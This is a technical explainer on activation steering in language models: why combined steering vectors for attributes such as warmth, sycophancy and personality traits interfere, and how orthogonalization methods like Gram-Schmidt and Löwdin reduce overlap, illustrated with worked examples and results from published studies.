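# Orthogonal subspaces for combining several behavioural attributes in one language model

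## Behaviours as directions inside a language model

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves by editing the numbers it computes while it produces text. Developers add a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state without changing the prompt or the model's weights (the parameters set by training). Depending on the vector, the output becomes warmer or more cautious, or switches to German. Developers often want several such attributes at once, but when they add several vectors together, the effects can weaken, exaggerate or cancel one another. One proposed remedy is to give each attribute its own orthogonal subspace, a set of directions inside the model at right angles to those of every other attribute. Moving the model's state along one attribute's directions then leaves its position along the others unchanged.

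Controlling one attribute is rarely enough. A psychotherapy model, for example, should be warm towards patients without being sycophantic, that is, without agreeing with whatever they propose. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives the example of a patient who feels low and wants to eat ice cream to feel better. Steering up sycophancy without adding warmth makes the model agree, with no warnings and little comfort. Steering up both makes it comfort the patient and still agree. The model sympathises while weighing the drawbacks and suggesting something healthier only when warmth is steered up and sycophancy down.

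That last combination is hard to get with or without steering. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on conversations in which they had rewritten the replies to be warmer while keeping the same content. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. When the researchers instead trained three of the models on replies rewritten to be colder, error rates mostly stayed near the original level or fell, so training itself does not explain the damage. They hypothesise that warm language and a reluctance to contradict people occur together in the human writing from which models learn. If so, raising a model's warmth by any method is likely to make it somewhat more sycophantic.

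### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is an activation. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta that steering researchers use a great deal, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, according to Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*

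Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, writes the computation at one position as

$$\tilde{h} = h + \text{attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \tilde{h} + \text{mlp}(\tilde{h})$$

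where the attention term also draws on earlier positions. The plus signs are what matter here. Each part adds its result to the vector already there and does not replace it, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. A vector that someone adds at layer 13 therefore stays in the sum at layer 14 and at every layer after it. The later layers also compute on the altered sum, and since those computations are not linear, the eventual change in the text need not be proportional to the change in the activation.

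### How to make and use a steering vector

The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. They start from two-option questions in which one option shows the attribute and the other shows its opposite. One of their questions, for the attribute of corrigibility (accepting correction and modification by developers), asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They make two copies of the question, put "A" at the end of one and "B" at the end of the other, run both through the model, and record the activation at the position of the letter. Call the activation $h^+$ for the answer that shows the attribute and $h^-$ for the other. The steering vector is the average difference over all the pairs:

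$$v = \text{mean}(h^+ - h^-)$$

The two copies differ in a single letter, so most of what they share, such as the topic and the wording, cancels in the subtraction, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise. If "A" always marked the attribute, the difference between the letters would remain in the average, so *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomises which option shows the attribute.

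Averaging cannot remove a property that reliably accompanies the attribute in the examples. If the warm answers in a dataset also tend to be the agreeable ones, the "warmth" vector contains agreeableness too. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect something like this in their data, where some items seem to show both warmth and sycophancy although each was meant to capture only one.

To steer, one adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes:

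$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the attribute and a negative one weakens it. Panickssery and colleagues add the scaled vector at one layer, at every token position after the user's prompt. They tried every layer and found that layer 13 and its neighbours were the most effective in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. These layers are slightly deeper than the point where activations begin to cluster by behaviour as well as by answer letter. With the sycophancy vector added at $\alpha = 2$, the model was asked whether people should eat only dessert at every meal and called it a great idea. At $\alpha = -2$, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat.

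Akar compares methods related to CAA. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts. Inference-Time Intervention shifts only the outputs of selected attention heads. Representation Engineering uses the main axis of variation among the activation differences instead of their mean. All of them steer the model using a direction and a strength.

The strength $\alpha$ is hard to set because it has no natural unit. Vectors for different attributes have different lengths, so Panickssery and colleagues rescale them to a common length, and Raj also reports each push as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. Even then, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present in the context, so $\alpha$ alone does not determine how the model behaves. Adding warmth and conciseness at equal strengths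 may therefore change the two behaviours by different amounts.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this depends on the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation further along that direction contains more of the concept. The intuition comes from older work on word vectors, where king − man + woman is close to queen.

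In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three readings of the hypothesis. Under the subspace reading, the differences between matched pairs (king and queen, man and woman) all lie along one line. Under the measurement reading, a simple linear formula applied to the activation can predict the concept's value. Under the intervention reading, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing other concepts. Meeting that last condition is the main difficulty in combining attributes, because a vector that reliably raises sycophancy may also change other attributes.

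*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. The strong version is false. Some models, for example, represent the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not represented as a direction does not rule out that others are. The survey therefore proposes making the claim about one feature at a time and specifying the model, layer and data.

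A model trained on move records of the board game Othello shows how much this matters. Linear probes (simple linear classifiers fitted to the activations) identified stones as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but as "mine" or "yours" with 99%. The activations encoded the board linearly, but probing for colour missed this. Probing for "warmth" as a researcher defines it could miss a linear feature in the same way.

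Lee and colleagues also distinguish features that a probe can read out of an activation from features that the model's later computation uses. Steering experiments do test directly whether the model uses a feature, but Lee and colleagues find that much of the steering literature assumes the hypothesis without testing it. The mathematical results that support the hypothesis concern the last layer, whereas steering tends to work best in the middle layers.

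There is decent evidence that CAA vectors work because of their direction. Raj compared them with random vectors of the same length, and with vectors made from the same examples after randomly swapping which answer counted as positive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the CAA vectors shifted the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the controls shifted it by almost nothing. However, this doesn't show that an attribute has only one direction.

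### The geometry on a small example

In a toy model whose activations have three numbers instead of 4,096, the warmth direction could be $w = (1, 0, 0)$, the sycophancy direction $s = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the current activation $h = (2, 1, 3)$.

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so $w \cdot s = 1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0 = 0.6$. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, and both directions here have length 1. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, so it is also 0.6 here. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The overlap between two attributes is the cosine similarity between their directions.

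The projection of $h$ onto a direction is the part of $h$ that lies along it. If the direction has length 1, the dot product gives the size of the projection, which is $h \cdot w = 2$ for $w$ and $h \cdot s = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$ for $s$. In real models, Panickssery and colleagues found that the dot product between a token's activation and a steering vector roughly tracks how much of the behaviour that token shows. For example, phrases like "I cannot help" had positive dot products with the refusal vector.

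Steering towards warmth with $\alpha = 1$ changes the activation to $(3, 1, 3)$ and raises its projection on $w$ from 2 to 3, as intended. It also raises the projection on $s$ from 2 to 2.6. This unwanted increase of 0.6 is $\alpha$ times the overlap.

Suppose we add $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ instead. This vector is orthogonal to $s$, since their dot product is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, so the new activation $(2.8, 0.4, 3)$ still has a projection of 2 on $s$. However, warmth increases by only 0.8, compared with 1 before.

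A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a few directions. Combinations of $w$ and $s$, for example, fill the plane of vectors whose third number is zero. An orthonormal basis for a subspace is a set of mutually orthogonal directions of length 1 whose combinations fill that subspace, here $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. To project a vector onto the subspace, one adds up its projections onto each basis direction, which for $h$ gives $(2, 1, 0)$. The remainder, $(0, 0, 3)$, lies in the orthogonal complement, the set of vectors orthogonal to everything in the subspace. An edit confined to the plane cannot change this remainder. In Llama 2 7B, the complement of a two-attribute plane has 4,094 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for other attributes.

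Here, two directions are at a right angle when their ordinary dot product is zero. Park and colleagues argue that a different measure of angle, their causal inner product, fits the meaning of concepts better.

### Scoring behaviour

Projections are facts about activations. To find out what happened to the behaviour, researchers mostly use one of two kinds of score.

The kind of measurement that takes less compute uses multiple-choice items and never generates a full answer. Before a model picks its next token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every candidate token. Raj converts the logits of the two answer options into a probability for the option that shows the attribute, then averages that probability over items. Ogasawara and colleagues use the average difference between the two logits, and also count the share of items on which the attribute's option scores higher. The average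 difference is more sensitive because it registers changes that don't alter which option scores higher, such as when steering moves the difference from −2 to −0.5 on an item.

Panickssery and colleagues report that, on this kind of test, adding the corrigibility vector to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector failed to raise the average probability of the sycophantic answer, which fell slightly from 0.63 to 0.60.

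The second kind of score comes from a judge, another language model that reads free text and rates how strongly it shows the attribute. Panickssery and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ratings from 1 to 10 and checked a sample by hand. Raj asked GPT-5.6 Sol for ratings from 0 to 4, without telling it which model had written the text or in which direction that model was steered. Raj did not check the ratings against human ones.

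The two kinds of score can disagree. Raj took settings selected on multiple-choice items and applied them to open questions in four models:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering moved sycophancy in the intended direction. Steering refusal upwards left it slightly below where it started, and hallucination increased with steering in either direction. Results based only on answer letters therefore deserve some suspicion.

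Neither score means much without a check on coherence, meaning whether the steered text is fluent and makes sense. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones degraded the writing. Researchers usually assess coherence with a judge model or compute perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Raj chose settings meant to preserve performance on three standard ability tests, but perplexity on Wikipedia text still rose by 6.63% on average, and some steered answers from Llama 3.1 never ended.

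### Overlap and cross-attribute effect

With a behavioural score in hand, one can ask how steering one attribute changes another. Write $B_j$ for the score on attribute $j$. The cross-attribute effect of $i$ on $j$ is

$$T_{i \to j} = B_j(\text{while steering } i) - B_j(\text{without steering})$$

Overlap is symmetric and can be calculated from the two vectors with simple arithmetic. Measuring the cross-attribute effect requires an experiment, and warmth may not affect sycophancy as much as sycophancy affects warmth. Papers on steering easily conflate the two measures by treating orthogonal vectors as independent behaviours.

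Raj measured overlap and cross-attribute effect for every ordered pair of seven behaviours, at seven depths in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a push of the same relative size each time. Across the 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between the two was 0.29. It was positive in all four models, so overlap gives some information about which way the second behaviour will move. The correlation between their absolute values, which tests whether a larger overlap goes with a larger effect, was 0.042, indistinguishable from zero. Noise may account for some of that weakness, since most of the effects were small, with an average size of 0.036 at the most sensitive depth and at most 0.016 elsewhere. Even so, overlap alone was a poor predictor of how much the second behaviour would change.

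## Why added directions interfere

The simplest way to steer several attributes at once is to add all their vectors. If $v_k$ is the steering vector for attribute $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is its strength, the edit becomes

$$h' = h + \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$$

*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) reports an early test in which combining vectors mostly failed. The researchers made CAA vectors for five attributes in Llama 2 7B Chat: agreeableness, wealth-seeking, opposition to immigration, political sycophancy and myopia (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later). Used alone, every vector except the one for sycophancy could both increase and decrease its attribute. The researchers then merged the five in eight ways, by summing or averaging them, with or without weighting each by its best individual strength, and adding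 or subtracting the result. Only myopia still moved substantially in the intended direction, and not in every version. Adding the merged vector mostly reduced the model's opposition to immigration, when it should have increased it. Some versions made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

Four problems can produce failures like these. The vectors can overlap, they can differ in length, their sum can make the activation abnormally long, and an early edit can shift the activations that a later vector was made for. Calculations on the vectors alone can reveal the first two problems, but detecting the other two requires running the steered model.

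### Overlap

*GEMS* (Deng, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.87 between the directions for empathy and accountability at one layer of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. If $a$ and $b$ are vectors of length 1 along these two directions, adding $a$ raises the projection on $a$ by 1 and the projection on $b$ by 0.87, so steering towards empathy also steers almost as strongly towards accountability. Adding both vectors raises each projection by 1.87, nearly double the intended amount.

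Raising one attribute while lowering the other is much harder:

$$(a - b) \cdot a = 1 - 0.87 = 0.13, \qquad (a - b) \cdot b = 0.87 - 1 = -0.13$$

Cancellation removes 87% of each push. Making the psychotherapy model warm but not sycophantic requires this kind of combination. To make up for the cancellation, the strengths would have to be about 7.7 times as large, giving an edit of length 3.9. With orthogonal vectors, an edit of length 1.4 would have the same effect.

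Overlap can also be negative. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. The cosines ranged from −0.45, between concise and expert, to 0.46, between casual and empathetic. If each vector has length 1, adding the concise and expert vectors together raises the projection onto each by only 0.55, while adding the casual and empathetic vectors raises it by 1.46. Changing one vector's strength to correct this also changes the projection onto the other, so a developer has to tune all the strengths together, accounting for ten pairwise overlaps among the five tones.

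Adding the directions at a different layer doesn't necessarily reduce interference. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the same pair of tones could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so a layer that suits one pair may be a poor choice for a different pair.

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that when two traits overlap negatively and the first trait's vector is added at a fixed strength, no strength $\lambda$ for the second vector achieves both traits. This result depends on keeping the first strength fixed. In the concise-expert example, raising both strengths to 1.82 brings both projections back to 1. The edit then has a length of 1.9, compared with 1.4 for orthogonal vectors, so negative overlap of this size requires a larger edit but does not make the combination geometrically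 impossible.

### Unequal lengths

Two vectors can interfere even when they are orthogonal. If one has length 2.8 and the other length 1, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the longer vector and only 0.34 with the shorter, so most of the edit goes towards the longer vector's attribute.

The ratio of 2.8 comes from Ghasemi and colleagues, who measured vectors for personality traits such as humour and empathy, again in Llama 3.2 3B. It is the length of the longest vector divided by that of the shortest at layer 7. The ratio was 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21. The trait with the longest vector also changed with depth, so weights that balance the traits at one layer may unbalance them at another.

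Rescaling every vector to the same length removes this problem, although vectors of equal length can still have unequal effects on behaviour. Unequal lengths are also unlikely to fully explain the 2024 failure. At layer 15, van der Weij and colleagues found that the best strengths for adding the vectors individually ranged from 0.5 for agreeableness to 2 for myopia, so an unweighted sum was bound to add some vectors at the wrong strength. But weighting each vector by its own best strength didn't fix the merged vector.

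### Growth of the activation's norm

The length of an activation, called its norm, normally grows from layer to layer because every layer adds something to the residual stream. Steering adds more at each layer where it is applied.

Deng made vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism (terse, unadorned writing) and added all three at every layer from 9 to 20 of Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. The table gives the norms at a strength of 0.5.

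| Layer | Unsteered norm | Steered norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.33 | 10.20 | 1.09 |
| 12 | 10.46 | 17.61 | 1.68 |
| 15 | 11.08 | 29.13 | 2.63 |
| 18 | 13.38 | 45.53 | 3.40 |
| 24 | 35.30 | 73.19 | 2.07 |
| 31 | 84.65 | 91.92 | 1.09 |

The length of the sum grows faster when the vectors overlap. Three vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 1.7 if they are orthogonal, but 2.8 if their pairwise cosines are 0.82, which is about the average for Deng's vectors at layer 14.

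By layer 18 the activations were more than three times their usual length. Deng argues that they were outside the range seen in training, so the later layers could not process them properly. The output did become incoherent. On a test prompt, the unsteered model gave the word "we" a 43% chance of coming next, while the steered model's most likely next word, "self", had only an 11% chance. The steered model then wrote about "self-moralizing certainties of self-vulnerability". Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 15 without steering to 22 at a strength of 0.05, 100 at 0.1, 9,091 at 0.2 and more than 120,000 at 0.5.

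This experiment changes the direction of the activations as well as their length, so it can't show on its own that length did the damage. The norm had also nearly returned to normal by the last layer, yet the output was still ruined. Deng's own steering method gives better evidence that length matters, because it holds the norm of each attention output fixed and kept perplexity near normal even with the vectors left overlapping. Steering at one layer, as CAA does, is less risky because it adds its vector only once.

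Deng also looked for the effects of overlap among the three vectors, whose pairwise cosines were between 0.74 and 0.87 at the three layers reported. When Deng added each vector alone, the last layer's activation had a cosine of 0.64 to 0.66 with the intended direction. When Deng added them together, the cosines were only 0.38 to 0.43. Deng attributes the drop to the vectors' shared part accumulating and outweighing what is distinctive about each.

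A simple model shows how that could happen. Suppose each vector consists of a shared direction $c$ and a private direction $u_i$, all at right angles. For a pairwise cosine of 0.82,

$$v_i = 0.91\,c + 0.42\,u_i, \qquad v_1 + v_2 + v_3 = 2.72\,c + 0.42\,(u_1 + u_2 + u_3)$$

The shared part has tripled while each private part has stayed the same, so the attributes become harder to tell apart. This doesn't explain the fall in alignment, because each vector is mostly the shared part and the sum still has a cosine of 0.94 with every one of them. Something in the later layers must have lowered the alignment, and Deng measured it at a strength of 0.5, where the model was already producing nonsense. The fall from about 0.65 to about 0.4 is good evidence that the combination failed, but it only weakly supports overlap as the cause.

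### Shift

A developer who makes a vector for layer 20 normally uses activations from the unsteered model. If another vector is already acting at layer 10, layer 20 receives different activations.

The layers between the early edit and layer 20 are not linear, so the edit may move the layer 20 activations of the positive examples further than those of the negative ones, or in another direction. The vector for layer 20 may then no longer match the attribute. The edit would be harmless if it moved every activation at layer 20 by the same amount, because the difference between the positive and negative examples would not change.

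Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, treat interference as the main obstacle to steering several personality traits at once. They tried to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable, applying each trait's vector at its own layer. They compared fitting all the vectors on unsteered activations with fitting them in sequence, so that each later vector also took account of activations already shifted by the earlier ones. GPT-4 scored the traits from 1 to 5.

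| | Perplexity | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | low | high | high | low |
| Unsteered | 9.95 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 |
| Fitted independently | 27.16 | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 |
| Fitted in sequence | 14.54 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 |

The independent vectors nearly tripled perplexity and barely changed the traits. This is consistent with the shift explanation, but fitting the vectors in sequence also made them overlap much less, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the shift from that of the overlap.

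The 2024 experiments suggest that shift is sometimes minor. Van der Weij and colleagues had expected a vector at layer 10 to disrupt one at layer 11. When they added one of their five vectors at each layer from 11 to 15, myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as well as they had when steered individually. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded more weakly and less reliably. At moderate strengths, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell by only a couple of percentage points. Spreading the vectors over several layers worked better than merging them at one, even though it exposed them to shift.

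### How much overlap is a lot

Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so in $d$ dimensions they average $1/d$, and the vector's projection on any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is about 0.016 for Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, and 0.020 for Deng's model, which has 2,560. The smallest overlap among Deng's three vectors was 0.74, which is 37 times the chance level.

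*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports baseline cosines within about ±0.03 for random directions. For five of eight concepts, the vector made from text and the vector made from images had a cosine between 0.14 and 0.60.

Besides the chance level, one needs to know how similar two estimates of the same direction are when they come from different data. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured this for emotions in a speech model by building each direction twice, once from each half of the speakers. The two versions of "angry" had a cosine of 0.65, while "angry" and "surprised" had one of 0.60. The two versions of "happy" had a cosine of 0.60, while "happy" and "surprised" had one of 0.59. A seemingly moderate cosine of 0.6 therefore meant that two emotions had almost the same direction. "Sad" was far more distinct, as the cosine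 between its two versions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the nearest other emotion. The size of this gap separated the emotions that steering could produce from those that it couldn't.

### Where the overlap comes from

Some overlap comes from the way researchers build the vectors. Deng subtracted the activation for one base prompt, a memo about a cancelled project, from the activations for three abstract statements about empathy, accountability and minimalism. All three vectors therefore contain the same subtracted term. If the four activations had been mutually orthogonal and equally long, that term alone would have given each pair of vectors a cosine similarity of 0.5. The statements also resemble one another in style and differ from the memo in the same ways, which probably explains some of the remaining overlap.

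Other kinds of shared material have the same effect. In the speech model, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers for both. *HyperSteer* (2025), which trains a network to generate steering vectors, attributes some of the similarity between vectors for different concepts to shared prompt templates and sentence structure. Prompt format can also make vectors for the same attribute differ. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors made from the same datasets with different prompt types and reports cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

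Contrast examples can also vary two attributes at once, as Ogasawara and colleagues suspected of their warmth and sycophancy data. Ghasemi and colleagues' tone prompts have this problem. They contrast a friendly casual tone with a stiff, bureaucratic one, and a compassionate empathetic tone with a cold, clinical one. Both contrasts run from cold to warm, so a positive overlap is unsurprising. The expert tone calls for advanced terminology and research citations, which add length, while the concise tone calls for as few words as possible. The casual and expert tones also change vocabulary in opposite ways. Better examples, such as ones with experts who are brief, could remove some of this overlap.

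Orthogonal subspaces cannot remove overlap that the model learned. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so it cannot make all their directions orthogonal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small networks that correlated features distort the arrangement that independent features would take, and sometimes merge into one.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, explain why overlap can be useful to a network. They trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, and then to reconstruct the records. With feature $i$ stored along direction $w_i$, the network reconstructs it as

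$$\hat{f}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and $b_i$ is a learned offset. The sum is the interference from other words. If the words were unrelated, it would be noise. But "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so giving them overlapping directions lets the presence of one help to reconstruct the other. Related words clustered most clearly when the researchers compressed the records heavily or penalised large weights during training, as developers of language models commonly do.

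Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesise that warm and agreeable replies occur together in human writing. If so, a language model may learn overlapping directions for warmth and agreeableness for a similar reason. This is an extrapolation, since Prieto and colleagues studied words in small networks, not behaviours in a language model. But it suggests that some of the overlap reflects a real association that the model uses, so removing the overlap from a steering vector may also remove part of the attribute.

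### What has changed since 2024

Plain addition now looks more promising than it did in 2024. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suspected that some earlier failures came from poor choices of layer and strength. They tested vectors for output language and for conciseness in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Language steering worked best at earlier layers and conciseness at middle ones. At the latest layer tested, language steering failed at every strength, even without a second vector, so a failure caused by a poor choice of layer can be mistaken for interference. When the researchers added each vector at its own best layer and strength, the models answered briefly and in the requested language.

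The two vectors were nearly orthogonal, and Kang and colleagues found that combinations became less reliable as the cosine rose. Language and brevity are also almost unrelated attributes. Results at a single layer are still poor for attributes that are more alike. Ghasemi and colleagues added tone vectors in three models, using the largest strength that kept the text coherent. Adding one tone raised a judge's score for it by 1.9 to 2.8 points out of 10. The average gain was 0.7 to 0.9 points with two tones and 0.3 to 0.6 with three. Part of this decline may come from the judge, which gave unsteered answers higher scores when it rated several tones at once, leaving less room for improvement.

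Adding directions can still work when they overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that correlated personality vectors still had predictable side effects on other traits when combined. A developer can compensate for these side effects by changing the vectors' strengths, as long as the larger edit doesn't damage the text.

The right direction for a combination of attributes may not be a sum of their separate directions. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models play fictional characters and scored each character on eight personality dimensions. For twelve pairs of dimensions, they made a joint vector directly from the characters with the highest and lowest combined scores, then tried to rebuild it as a weighted sum of the two separate vectors. The matching pair of vectors did this better than unrelated pairs, but could not reproduce a substantial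 part of the joint vector. Some of this remainder may be noise, because each vector came from only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring characters. The researchers also didn't test whether the remainder affects behaviour. If it does, adding the separate vectors would leave out something that affects the combined behaviour, even if those vectors were orthogonal.

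## Making existing directions orthogonal

Overlap between steering vectors is the easiest source of interference to remove. A developer who already has the vectors can do it with a little arithmetic, without collecting new examples or training anything.

The usual methods replace each vector with a weighted combination of the original vectors, choosing weights that make the new vectors overlap less. The new vectors span the same subspace as the old ones, so they allow only edits that were already possible with the old vectors at other strengths. They do change the effect of increasing one vector's strength while leaving the others alone, which matters to anyone who doesn't want to retune every attribute whenever one changes.

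### Gram-Schmidt: one vector at a time

The Gram-Schmidt procedure goes through the vectors in order and subtracts from each one its projections on those before it. For steering vectors $d_1, \dots, d_k$ of length 1, it starts with $e_1 = d_1$ and continues with

$$r_j = d_j - \sum_{i<j} (d_j \cdot e_i)\, e_i, \qquad e_j = \frac{r_j}{\|r_j\|}$$

Deng's directions for empathy and accountability, $a$ and $b$, had a cosine similarity of 0.87. Starting with empathy keeps $a$ whole and turns $b$ into

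$$r = b - 0.87a, \qquad \|r\| = \sqrt{1 - 0.87^2} = 0.49$$

The accountability vector has lost half its length. Rescaling it to length 1 doesn't change its direction, which is now 60 degrees away from $b$. Starting with accountability would change empathy by the same amount instead. Torun (2025), in *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification*, compares such procedures for use in quantum physics and considers this dependence on order the most serious drawback of Gram-Schmidt. With more vectors, the later ones lose more length. For three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.82, the remaining lengths are 1, 0.57 and 0.51.

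The order also determines which attribute is protected from steering on the other. Steering along $r$ no longer changes the projection on $a$, but $a$ is unchanged, so steering towards empathy still raises the projection on $b$ by 0.87. To stop warmth from raising sycophancy, a developer would put sycophancy first and subtract the sycophancy component from the warmth vector.

### Löwdin: all vectors at once

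The Swedish physicist Per-Olov Löwdin formulated a symmetric alternative in 1950 for calculations on electron orbitals. With the steering vectors as the rows of a matrix $D$, the matrix $G = DD^T$ contains all their dot products, and the new vectors are the rows of

$$D' = (DD^T)^{-1/2} D$$

Here $G^{-1/2}$ is the positive symmetric matrix that gives the inverse of $G$ when multiplied by itself. The new vectors are orthonormal because $D'D'^T = G^{-1/2} G\, G^{-1/2}$, which is the identity matrix. No vector comes first, so the order makes no difference. For empathy and accountability,

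$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.87 \\ 0.87 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1/2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.75 & -1.02 \\ -1.02 & 1.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

so $a' = 1.75a - 1.02b$ and $b' = 1.75b - 1.02a$. Torun describes the two-vector case as a rotation. The original vectors are 29.5 degrees apart, and each turns outwards by 30.2 degrees until they are at a right angle. Each new vector then has a cosine of 0.86 with its original.

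*Orthogonalization Procedures and the Localization of Wannier Functions* (1957) proves that no other orthonormal set is as close to the original vectors, measured by the sum of squared distances. That sum is 0.54 for this pair, compared with 1.01 for Gram-Schmidt with rescaling. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) proves a similar result in statistics. Of the methods that make variables uncorrelated with equal variance, one built from an inverse square root keeps each variable as correlated as possible with its original.

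Although $a'$ is orthogonal to $b'$, its cosine with the original accountability direction $b$ is still 0.50. Steering along $a'$ therefore still moves the activation towards accountability as the developer first measured it, though less than steering along $a$, whose cosine with $b$ is 0.87. Making each vector orthogonal to the other's original would require $a - 0.87b$ and $b - 0.87a$, which have a cosine of −0.87 with each other. If two directions overlap, no pair of vectors in their plane can be orthogonal to each other and also each be orthogonal to the other's original.

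Adding both new vectors gives $0.73(a + b)$, and subtracting one from the other gives $2.77(a - b)$. At equal strengths, Löwdin's method therefore changes only the size of the combined edit. It weakens the edit that raises both attributes, which plain addition makes too strong, and strengthens the edit that raises empathy while lowering accountability, in which the original vectors mostly cancel.

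### Removing only part of the overlap

Some methods accept a little overlap in return for vectors closer to the originals. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tried two such methods alongside Gram-Schmidt and Löwdin. Shrunken whitening mixes the matrix of dot products with the identity matrix before taking the inverse square root:

$$D' = \big((1-\gamma)G + \gamma I\big)^{-1/2} D$$

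At $\gamma = 0$ this is Löwdin's method, and at $\gamma = 1$ it leaves the vectors alone. Partial projection instead works on pairs, and only on those whose cosine is larger in size than a threshold $\tau$. It subtracts a fraction $\rho$ of the projection:

$$d_i \leftarrow d_i - \rho\,(d_i \cdot d_j)\, d_j \quad \text{if } |\cos(d_i, d_j)| > \tau$$

The table applies each method to the empathy and accountability pair, with empathy first where order matters.

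| Method | Cosine between the new vectors | Empathy's cosine with its original | Accountability's cosine with its original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Gram-Schmidt | 0 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Löwdin | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Shrunken whitening, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Shrunken whitening, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Partial projection, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.66 | 1 | 0.95 |

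Subtracting half the projection of one direction onto the other lowers their cosine similarity only from 0.87 to 0.66. The subtraction halves the shared component but also shortens the vector, so the cosine falls by less than half.

Bhandari and colleagues applied the methods to vectors for the Big Five personality traits in Llama 3 8B and reported how much of its original signal each vector kept.

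| Method | Largest remaining cosine | Signal retained |
|---|---|---|
| Gram-Schmidt | below 0.00000001 | −1.00 to 0.63 |
| Löwdin | below 0.00000001 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Shrunken whitening | below 0.00000001 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Full projection above a cosine of 0.5 | 0.466 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
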